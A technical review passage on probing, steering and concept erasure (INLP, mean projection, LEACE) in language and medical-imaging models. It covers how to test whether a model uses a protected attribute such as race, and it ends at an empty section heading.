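Steering means adding a direction to a hidden activation and observing how the output changes. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing with steering in six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. On four kinds of task, a linear probe could read the target from every size after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then added the probe's direction and measured the change in the correct answer's score relative to the best wrong one. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, the effect was no different from that of random directions. Steering pushed the answer the wrong way in four combinations, all early in training, and helped in only one.

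This result calls for caution because the tasks contrast answer formats, and a near-perfect probe after so little training suggests that the target was easy to read from the wording of the prompt. Xun's measurements were also too coarse to detect small effects in the two largest models, where the noise level was about 0.03. The biggest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016. However, Xun reports that stronger pushes, within the range tested, made no difference.

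Ravulapalli and Chadha got steering to work much earlier in training. Their task required the model to recall which item a prompt had paired with a name. When it answered wrongly, they moved its activation in the direction from the wrong answer to the correct one, by half the activation's own length. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000, where a random push of the same size corrected 12. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 of 214 errors at step 8,000 and 159 of 182 at the end of training. The delay between when a concept can be read and when it can be steered therefore depends on the task and the push. It may also depend on the concept, because anger and fear became steerable at earlier checkpoints than surprise, disgust and sadness in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025).

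Even at the end of training, how accurately a probe reads an attribute is a poor guide to how well steering can change the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) decoded which category a thing belongs to, then tried to change the model's answer by steering. For animals and other organisms, decoding was 90% accurate in Llama 3.2 3B and steering succeeded in 65% of cases. In Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80% and 12%. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation (0.004) across the layers of the speech recognizer Whisper between how well a probe read the speaker's sex or gender and how much steering helped. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64.

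One cause is the choice of direction. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions the output was most sensitive to, detection accuracy fell by only 3%, while the median steering effect rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. Two directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but differ greatly in their steering effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise advises against steering with a probe's direction without first checking how well it steers.

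If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores a suppressed attribute, because steering along another direction might have had one. An effect from strong steering is also weak evidence that the model uses the attribute, because the unmodified model may never use that direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha note this limitation in their own repairs.

### The dispute over race in chest X-rays

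In medical imaging, it is easy to confuse evidence that an attribute is present with evidence that a model uses it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUROC was above 0.9. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and predicting it from the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

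Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on race directly, so their result shows that the images contain information about race. It doesn't show that a network trained to detect disease encodes race, let alone uses it. They nevertheless write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. Their evidence for those outcomes comes from earlier work, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities themselves. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), one of the papers they rely on, found that classifiers consistently missed disease more often in under-served groups.

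Even if race can be read from a classifier's hidden layers and its error rates differ by race, the classifier may not use race to make its predictions. It could miss more disease in one group because that group's images are worse, its labels are less reliable, or its disease is at an earlier stage. A model might also use race and still have equal error rates.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses the protected characteristics it encodes. Among other methods, they resample the test set to compare groups with a similar make-up. If a disparity between racial groups disappears when the groups match in age and disease rates, less of it can be attributed to race.

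Later work examined the disease models themselves. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that new output layers, fitted to frozen networks trained to detect disease, could predict age, race and sex. This shows that the disease models encode these attributes, and the study links the encoding to gaps in fairness. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests this link by measuring the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair their predictions are. This is better evidence than a single probe because it tests whether the models' behaviour changes with the encoding. But models that encode race less may also differ in other ways that affect fairness.

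The question is easier when the readout is linear, as when a hospital fits a simple disease classifier to a large pretrained network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, treat encoding and linear use as separate questions for such networks. The difference is visible in the algebra. If the classifier has weights w, and two groups of patients with the same diagnosis have average activations μ₁ and μ₀, their average scores differ by:

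w · (μ₁ − μ₀)

A probe can succeed if the groups differ along any direction, but this gap depends only on how much they differ along w. Even a large gap might reflect how ill the patients are.

It is also unclear whether a successful race probe detects race itself or a confounder. Gichoya and colleagues found no confounder that explained their results. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and generalized poorly to other hospitals. Its experiments suggest that the networks were inferring race from known confounders. A race probe could therefore succeed on a model that uses one of those confounders for a good medical reason, even if the model does not encode race itself.

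### Removal or non-use

Some researchers think a suppressed attribute must be unreadable from the hidden layers, and they have good reasons that apply whether or not the current readout uses it.

A successful probe matters for privacy because anyone who obtains hidden activations and some labelled examples can fit one. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear classifier on a pretrained chest X-ray network with three experienced radiologists, using 480 images balanced by sex, age and race, and concluded that the network encodes demographic information beyond human levels. A hospital that shares activations instead of images, believing them to be anonymous, may therefore disclose demographic information that its own staff couldn't see in the images, although the activations can't reveal more than the images themselves.

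Another reason is that readouts change. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks that relied on shortcuts such as the background and retrained only the last layer, on data where the shortcut didn't hold. The retrained networks depended much less on the shortcut. Conversely, if the encoder still carries the background, a new readout trained on biased data can use it again, as a new readout did with energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network.

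Those who require only that a model not use the attribute, such as Kumar and colleagues, reply that requiring its removal is too strict. Removal can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a balanced label and a balanced attribute agree in 80% of cases. If a layer is independent of the attribute, the model must predict label 1 equally often in both groups, say with probability p. The true rates of label 1 are 80% and 20%, so the error rates are at least |0.8 − p| and |0.2 − p|. Their average is never below 30%, which limits accuracy to 70%, even though a model that used only the genuine task features could be right every time.

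Requiring the layer to be independent of the attribute only among examples with the same label avoids this problem, since a layer that encodes only the label meets the requirement. This is usually the more sensible form of removal, but it leaves the attribute partly predictable from the label, so it doesn't fully protect privacy.

Gichoya and colleagues doubt that removal is feasible in medical imaging, because none of the filters, crops or reductions in resolution they tried isolated the information about race. They recommend testing for racial bias and designing models to equalize outcomes. Equalizing outcomes is a third standard, and it can conflict with non-use because it may require a model to treat groups differently.

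Whether a developer should remove the attribute or only make sure the model doesn't use it should depend on who will have access to the encoder or its activations. If the developer publishes the encoder or shares its activations, other people can train their own readouts, and only removal prevents those readouts from using the attribute. If the developer deploys a complete, fixed model and keeps its activations private, the attribute won't affect decisions as long as the model doesn't use it. But evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute applies only to the encoder and readout tested, so the developer has to test again after fine-tuning either.

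## Amnesic probing: erase the attribute and watch the output

A direct way to test whether a readout uses a decodable attribute is to erase the attribute from the hidden layer and let the same readout finish the computation. If the output changes, and no other damage from the erasure explains the change, the readout was using the attribute. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. The procedure is:

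1. Fit a probe to the hidden layer and confirm that it can read the attribute.
2. Transform the activations until a refitted probe can no longer read it.
3. Feed the transformed activations to the original readout, without retraining it.
4. Compare the outputs with those from the untouched activations.
5. Run two controls: remove the same number of random directions instead, and give the true attribute value back after the erasure.

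Adversarial removal is unsuitable for step 2 because it retrains the encoder, so the result would describe a different model.

### Iterative null-space projection

Elazar and colleagues erased attributes with iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. A linear probe with weights w responds to an activation h only through the product w · h. Subtracting the component of h along w makes that product zero for every input:

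h̃ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w · h = 2 and w · w = 1, so h̃ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gives every example the same score. The method is named after the probe's null space, the set of activations for which its weights give zero. For an attribute with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value, and the projection removes every direction that these vectors span.

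One projection is rarely enough. In an earlier example, changing the background moved the activation by (1, 0), but the probe used the direction (0.8, −0.6). Removing the probe's direction leaves (0.36, 0.48) of the background's effect, which is 60% of its original length, and a new probe can pick this up. INLP therefore works in rounds:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the current activations.
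2. Add the directions of its weights to the list of directions to remove.
3. Project the original activations away from everything on the list.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Elazar and colleagues stopped when the classifier's accuracy on development data was within one percentage point of that guess. Each new classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections left, so its directions are at right angles to the earlier ones. If Rᵢ is the projection onto the directions found in round i, the final transformation is P = I − (R₁ + … + Rₙ), where I leaves the activation unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues recompute P from this sum in every round, because multiplying many projections would accumulate rounding errors.

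INLP removes only what linear classifiers can read. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Linear erasure is therefore enough only if the readout is linear.

Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained the last layer after the erasure because they wanted a fairer classifier. Retraining shows how well a new last layer can do the task without the attribute. Amnesic probing keeps the original last layer because the aim is to learn what that layer uses.

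### What the two controls rule out

Removing directions from an activation can hurt a model's performance even if those directions have nothing to do with the attribute. The random-direction control measures this damage by removing as many directions as INLP did, chosen at random. If random removal does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the readout uses the attribute. In a 2025 reproduction, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal hurt performance more than INLP in two of three cases.

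Erasing an attribute can also remove information correlated with it. Erasing a word's grammatical role, for instance, may remove information about its position in the sentence. The restoration control tests whether losing the attribute is enough to explain the drop in performance. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 numbers to each erased activation, with a different set for each attribute value. They then fine-tuned these numbers and an enlarged output layer, keeping the rest of the network frozen. If performance doesn't recover, the erasure removed something that the attribute's value can't replace.

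A successful restoration is less conclusive, because the new output layer may learn to compensate for other losses. Even without erasure, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points when Elazar and colleagues supplied the true value and fine-tuned the model, so a restored model should be compared with that higher score, not with the original model's.

### Six properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT. In their main experiment, BERT saw every word of the text, and a readout matrix predicted the word at each position from BERT's last-layer activation there by scoring every word in the vocabulary. Before any erasure, these predictions were about 94% accurate.

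The experiments erased six linguistic properties, one at a time. Dependency labels describe a word's relation to another word, such as subject or object. Two more properties are part-of-speech tags, a fine-grained set with 45 values and a coarse set with 12. Named-entity labels mark names of people, places and so on. The last two mark where phrases begin and where they end.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoration |
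|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The evidence of use is clearest for coarse part of speech. Erasing it lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by less than 5, and restoring the tags brought accuracy back to the level expected after fine-tuning. By contrast, a probe read phrase start far more accurately than the 59.3% achieved by guessing, but erasing it didn't reduce the model's accuracy at all.

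The evidence for dependency labels is weak, even though they appear to be the most important property. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions to erase them, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed much other information. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words, and INLP removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the activation has. Erasure and random removal both gave 4.67% accuracy.

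Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.871). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The raw probe accuracies also have very different baselines. For named entities, always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%, so the probe's 93.5% is a gain of only about 7 points. Subtracting the baseline from each probe accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction, although that isn't significant either. The phrase markers are better evidence, because they show directly that a readout can leave a decodable property unused.

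The phrase-marker result applies only to the last layer. In the experiment with hidden words, erasing phrase markers did the most harm in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries there and then carry them to the last layer, where they no longer matter.

Later layers can recover an attribute that was erased from an early layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers may have used nonlinear traces, or information from the special tokens at the ends of the text, which the erasure left untouched. Anyone who erases an attribute from an early layer should therefore probe the later layers again before interpreting a small effect.

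### When the hoped-for result is no effect

The same procedure works on a model trained to ignore an attribute, but here the developer hopes that erasing the attribute won't change the output. Any flaw in the test that hides an effect could therefore make a model seem to ignore an attribute it still uses. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the attribute because, as Fel and colleagues point out, a penalty with a finite weight doesn't necessarily enforce its constraint exactly.

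Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) show in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* that an absence of effect can be misleading. Their models judged whether a sentence implied the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see an animal" implies "I didn't see a dog". The correct answer depended on only two features: how the two noun phrases were related, and whether the rest of the sentence kept or reversed the direction of the implication.

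In a RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy, erasing both features together lowered probe accuracy by 44 points but raised task accuracy by 0.3 points. Even erasing the correct answer lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. The same test on two other RoBERTa models changed accuracy by −16.5 and +0.1 points.

These results can't mean that the first model doesn't use the correct answer. After the erasure, a linear probe found the answer only about 41% of the time, but the readout still gave it 78% of the time from the same activations, so the readout must have used information that the probe missed. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the activations hold redundant copies of the answer and that INLP removed too little. They treat the readout as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear hidden layer, which could read what a linear probe can't.

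The random-direction control didn't expose the problem because INLP removes few directions when an attribute has only two or three values, and removing a few random directions from a large activation has almost no effect. In that case, finding that erasure does no more damage than random removal is uninformative. Erasing the task label is a better check. If the model still performs well afterwards, the erasure method can't show whether that readout uses any attribute.

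Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse operation, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP found. Keeping the directions for the correct answer, or for the relation between the phrases, quickly restored accuracy. The directions for the other feature did little better than random ones. The comparison needs many random draws, because some sets of just three random directions preserved the original accuracy while others did much worse.

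More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused, because redundant encodings or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

### Choosing an output measure

Overall accuracy can stay the same even if the model relies on the attribute. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in 80% of test images, and erasing the background changes accuracy like this:

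| Test images | Share | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Background doesn't match | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 88% | 88% |

If the model uses the shortcut, erasing the attribute should lower accuracy on the matching images, where the shortcut helped, and raise it on the others, where it misled the model. These changes cancel out in the overall accuracy, but they are visible when accuracy is measured separately for each combination of label and attribute.

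In BERT, too, the effect varied widely between parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech in the experiment with hidden words, overall accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%. For conjunctions it fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but for numerals only from 40.3% to 33.4%. BERT began to replace function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

A small overall drop in accuracy may hide a larger drop for some professions. In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022), INLP reduced gender-prediction accuracy on English text from 99.3% to 53.7%, while profession-prediction accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.1%. The average doesn't show whether those 1.8 points were spread evenly or came mostly from professions with few women or few men.

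Accuracy also misses changes that don't alter the model's choice. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions before and after erasure:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of each possible output before and after erasure. If the probability of the chosen class in a two-class task falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the decision stays the same, but D is 0.33 with natural logarithms. In BERT's last layer, erasing coarse part of speech gave a D of 3.21, while random removal gave 0.36. For phrase start, both values were 0.01, so the output distribution hardly changed either.

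A small test set can also miss a real effect. If erasure changes none of 1,000 decisions, it could still affect up to about 0.3% of decisions, at 95% confidence. A developer should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and test enough examples to detect it.

### Comparison with an unsuppressed model

Even a sensitive measure is not enough if the erasure is ineffective. Running the same test on a model trained on the same data without suppression can reveal this problem. The erasure must be fitted separately to each model because suppression can change the directions that encode the attribute. A reused erasure may remove little of the attribute. In the gender study, applying directions learned from Spanish text to English text lowered gender prediction only from 99.3% to 98.1%.

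| Effect in the unsuppressed model | Effect in the suppressed model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Suppression removed at least the use that this test can detect |
| Large | Large | The suppressed model still uses the attribute, or the erasure damages something else |
| None | None | The test isn't sensitive enough, or neither model uses the attribute |
| None | Large | Suppression may have introduced a new dependence on the attribute |

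The first row doesn't prove non-use, because suppression can also make a linear encoding nonlinear, as it did in Fel and colleagues' toy residual network. A nonlinear probe on the erased activations would reveal this.

Correlation between the attribute and the task label can also cause a false alarm. Suppose suppression worked perfectly, so the layer encodes only the task label, which agrees with the attribute in 80% of examples. INLP then removes the label's direction because that direction predicts the attribute. The classifier's accuracy drops to chance, as if the model had depended on the attribute. In the restoration control, supplying the true attribute value raises accuracy only to 80%, not to the original 100%, which suggests that the alarm may be false.

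Fitting INLP to data in which the label and attribute are unrelated avoids this error, because no classifier can then predict the attribute better than chance, so INLP removes nothing. For real data, Ravfogel and colleagues instead fit each round's classifier to examples from a single, randomly chosen task class, so it can't use the label to predict the attribute.

It is also unclear what erasing some attributes should produce. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, measures a concept's effect as the change in prediction after erasure. It uses this method only for medical symptoms, which can be absent, and calls erasure ill-defined for attributes such as gender and occupation, where the comparison is between two actual values. If the output changes after gender is erased, the model may be responding to an activation unlike any it would produce for a real person.

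### Evidence from debiased and medical models

No published study appears to apply the whole procedure, with both controls and an unsuppressed comparison model, to a trained network whose developers suppressed an attribute. The closest example is the toy network, in which Fel and colleagues removed the attribute again after it had reappeared.

Studies of debiased language models have mostly used tests other than amnesic probing. Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily probes could read the bias, without erasing it. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) retrained the classification layer of debiased models and compared their bias before and after. This can show whether bias returns with a new classification layer, but not whether the original layer used gender. *What Changed?* (2022) used causal mediation analysis, which traces how information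 flows through a model's components, to study the effects of gender debiasing on BERT and GPT-2.

The most thorough recent erasure study, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026), tested medical models that had not been trained to ignore an attribute. Sharma erased age and sex from the features of six pretrained networks for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left. Disease detection got worse in all 12 combinations of network and task. On PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09.

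The classifier may have used age because the patients with glaucoma were older than the healthy people. But glaucoma and ageing also change the same part of the eye, so erasing age could remove signs of disease too. To tell these explanations apart, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. If the classifier had used age only because it predicted the diagnosis, erasing age should no longer lower its performance on these pairs. After matching, erasure never lowered performance by more than 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts.

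Sharma's control is stricter than removing random directions. It randomly shuffles age and sex among the patients, then computes and removes the directions that separate these meaningless groups. Such directions tend to follow the main variation in the activations, which random directions mostly miss. In an early layer of one chest X-ray network, erasing age and sex from matched patients lowered performance by 0.023, but the shuffled version lowered it by 0.024. Without the control, the 0.023 drop would have looked like evidence that the network uses age and sex.

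Sharma also tested the method on cases with known answers. In one, Sharma shifted the features of patients with glaucoma half a standard deviation along the age direction, so that erasing age had to remove some disease signal. Performance fell by 0.125 across all patients, but among matched patients it fell by only 0.007 more than in the control, because the retrained classifier recovered much of the lost signal from correlated directions. The original readout can't adapt this way, which is another reason to leave it unchanged when testing what it uses.

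How well the networks encoded age didn't predict how much the classifiers depended on it. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variance in age using features from the retinal network RETFound and 34% using features from DINOv2. Yet erasing age and sex lowered the classifier's performance by 0.057 with RETFound and by 0.090 with DINOv2.

Fine-tuning RETFound on the same data barely changed its AUROC for glaucoma, which went from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But the model came to depend more on age, with the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rising from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

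## Choosing an erasure method and checking it

Amnesic probing depends on erasing the attribute and nothing else. Standard methods can remove too much, which makes the model seem to use an attribute it ignores, or too little, which hides real use.

### A false alarm with clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on their clean classifiers, which were trained on examples with only one attribute value. They froze each classifier and fitted INLP to datasets with different values of κ. An erasure that removes only the attribute should leave a clean classifier's accuracy unchanged.

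On MNLI, with negation words as the attribute, accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. On tweets, with gender or race as the attribute, accuracy ended below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied on negation, gender or race.

Training on a single attribute value doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the attribute, because the attribute never varies during training. But the MNLI classifier's performance collapsed only when label and attribute were correlated in the data used for INLP, so the correlation explains the collapse better than hidden use of negation does.

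One cause is that INLP's probe also uses task features. Suppose a layer has a profession feature p and a gender feature g, and the classifier outputs the sign of p. A probe that used only gender would have the direction (0, 1), but if the two features are correlated in the data, the direction can tilt to (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that direction out changes the first feature from p to 0.64p − 0.48g. Two people with p = 0.5, one with g = 1 and the other with g = −1, originally got the same answer. After the projection, the first scores −0.16 and the second 0.80, so the classifier now gives them different answers because of gender.

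The other cause is that INLP keeps removing directions as long as anything left in the layer predicts the attribute. Kumar and colleagues also used synthetic text, where the task was to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and faster at higher κ. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because at κ = 0.8, when accuracy first began to drop, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

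### Erasing with far fewer directions

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replace INLP's rounds with one projection. Let δ be the average activation with the attribute minus the average without it. Mean projection removes the component along δ:

h̃ = h − ((δ · h) / (δ · δ)) δ

The two averages are then equal. For gender in word vectors, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that the direction found by INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, depends on the points near the boundary, whereas the averages depend on all the points. But a few outliers can pull an average away from most of the data.

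INLP did better than mean projection on a word-similarity test and some tests of bias. But adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvements, so INLP's advantage on those tests came from changes unrelated to gender.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that an attribute is linearly erased, meaning that no linear probe trained with a convex loss (such as that of logistic regression) can beat a constant guess, if and only if the average activation is the same for every attribute value. Equal averages are enough because of Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear probe's average loss on the examples with a given attribute value is at least its loss at their average activation. If that average is the same for every value, the probe can do no better than if every example had the same activation.

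Many transformations make the averages equal. Among those that combine a linear map with a constant shift, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For an attribute with two values, it is:

h̃ = h − ((δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)) δ

Here μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. Both methods subtract a multiple of δ from the activation. Mean projection computes the multiple from the activation's component along δ, while LEACE computes it from a rescaled least-squares prediction of the attribute.

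LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes and only the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks for 85 pairs of facial attributes. Linear probes fitted and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new faces, linear probes had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network.

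### The three methods on BERT

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The first number in each cell is the accuracy after erasing the property, and the second is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

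| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

INLP failed its control for two of the properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. For fine part of speech, INLP used 765 projections on a 768-dimensional activation, whereas mean projection and LEACE each used 45. In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, INLP removed 585 directions for the same property and passed the control. The test's result can therefore depend on how many rounds of INLP are run.

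The method also affects which property seems to matter most. Erasing dependency labels did the most harm with INLP, but with LEACE it lowered accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 23 points for fine part of speech. Restoring the true values also worked better after the gentler methods. For fine part of speech, it brought accuracy back to 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 92.2% after INLP.

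These results favour mean projection and LEACE, but the random-direction control was also much easier for them to pass. Removing 45 random directions barely affects BERT, so passing doesn't show that either method removed only the attribute. The erasure was also slightly incomplete, since new probes for dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech still scored about 3 points above always guessing the most common value.

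The erasure method can also change where in the network an attribute seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. The earlier finding that BERT uses phrase boundaries in its middle layers also came from INLP, so it needs repeating with a method that removes fewer dimensions.

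Belrose and colleagues could apply LEACE at every layer because it does little damage, and doing so stops later layers from rebuilding a linear encoding. They fitted it to the first layer, passed the erased activations to the next layer, fitted it there, and continued through the remaining layers. In the language model LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, which is the same as mean projection for a binary attribute, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear probes from reading the attribute, but SAL made the effect of part of speech appear more than twice as large.

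LEACE can make activations longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. At certain layers of some models, this made the activations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL's projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased.

### How erasure can make a clean model depend on the attribute

Even one well-chosen projection can cause a false alarm. Suppose the hidden activation is h = (a, b), where the label a and the attribute b are each 1 or −1 equally often and agree in 80% of examples (κ = 0.8). The model outputs a, so it doesn't use b.

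Among examples with b = 1, the label is 1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, so its average is 0.6. The average activation is therefore (0.6, 1) when b = 1 and (−0.6, −1) when b = −1, and δ points along (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). Mean projection subtracts (0.6a + b)/1.36 times (0.6, 1), which changes the output to 0.735a − 0.441b. LEACE uses the least-squares prediction of b, which is b itself because the second unit stores it. It therefore subtracts b times (0.6, 1), which changes the output to a − 0.6b.

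| Label, attribute | Share of examples | Original output | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 1, −1 | 10% | 1 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| −1, 1 | 10% | −1 | −1.18 | −1.6 |
| −1, −1 | 40% | −1 | −0.29 | −0.4 |

The output still has the right sign in every row, so accuracy doesn't change. But flipping b, which had no effect before the erasure, moves the output by 0.88 after mean projection and by 1.2 after LEACE.

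The damage also shows up in accuracy if the first unit contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The original model is then right 97.7% of the time, whether or not label and attribute agree. After either erasure, its accuracy falls to 78.8% on examples where they agree and rises to 99.9% on the others. A model that had relied on the attribute as a shortcut would show the same pattern after losing it.

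The two standard controls wouldn't reveal the mistake. Removing one random direction from an activation with many dimensions does almost nothing, so the harm from the erasure would look specific to the erased attribute. The restoration control would also support the wrong conclusion, because a readout given the true value of b can add 0.6b back and recover a exactly.

Fitting the erasure on balanced data, where a and b are independent, prevents this because δ then points along (0, 1). Both methods turn h into (a, 0), and the output stays at a, even when the erasure is later applied to correlated data. Balanced data also help INLP, which then stops after removing the second unit instead of going on to remove the label.

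He and colleagues prove that the conflict doesn't come from a flaw in LEACE. When label and attribute are correlated, a score that follows only the label has different averages in the two attribute groups, here 0.6 and −0.6. An erasure that makes every such score average the same in both groups has to remove this difference, which it can do by destroying the linear label signal or by making the score depend on the attribute among examples with the same label.

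In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues found the same conflict. The label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a retrained linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before the erasure, but harder afterwards. Some of the drop may come from losing a shortcut, since the original classifier seems to have used the tubes. But detection also got worse when they compared only images without tubes.

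Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the differences between attribute groups within each label. In the two-unit example, it turns h into (a, 0.6a), so the output stays at a even if the fitting data are correlated. On the X-rays, it gave an AUROC of 0.865. But it needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute, and the X-ray data had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the face data, it helped mainly when label and attribute were strongly correlated.

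The erasure should therefore be fitted to data with equal numbers of each combination of label and attribute, or separately within each label. If κ = 1, both approaches need new examples of the missing combinations. Balancing the label doesn't remove correlations between the attribute and other information the task needs, such as how severe a disease is.

Because of the correlation floor, a correct erasure can then look like a failure if you run the probe on the original, correlated data. On the X-rays, classifiers given only the erased activations detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.857 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE. Within each diagnosis, where the label can't help predict tubes, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.767 and 0.771.

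### Keeping the task information

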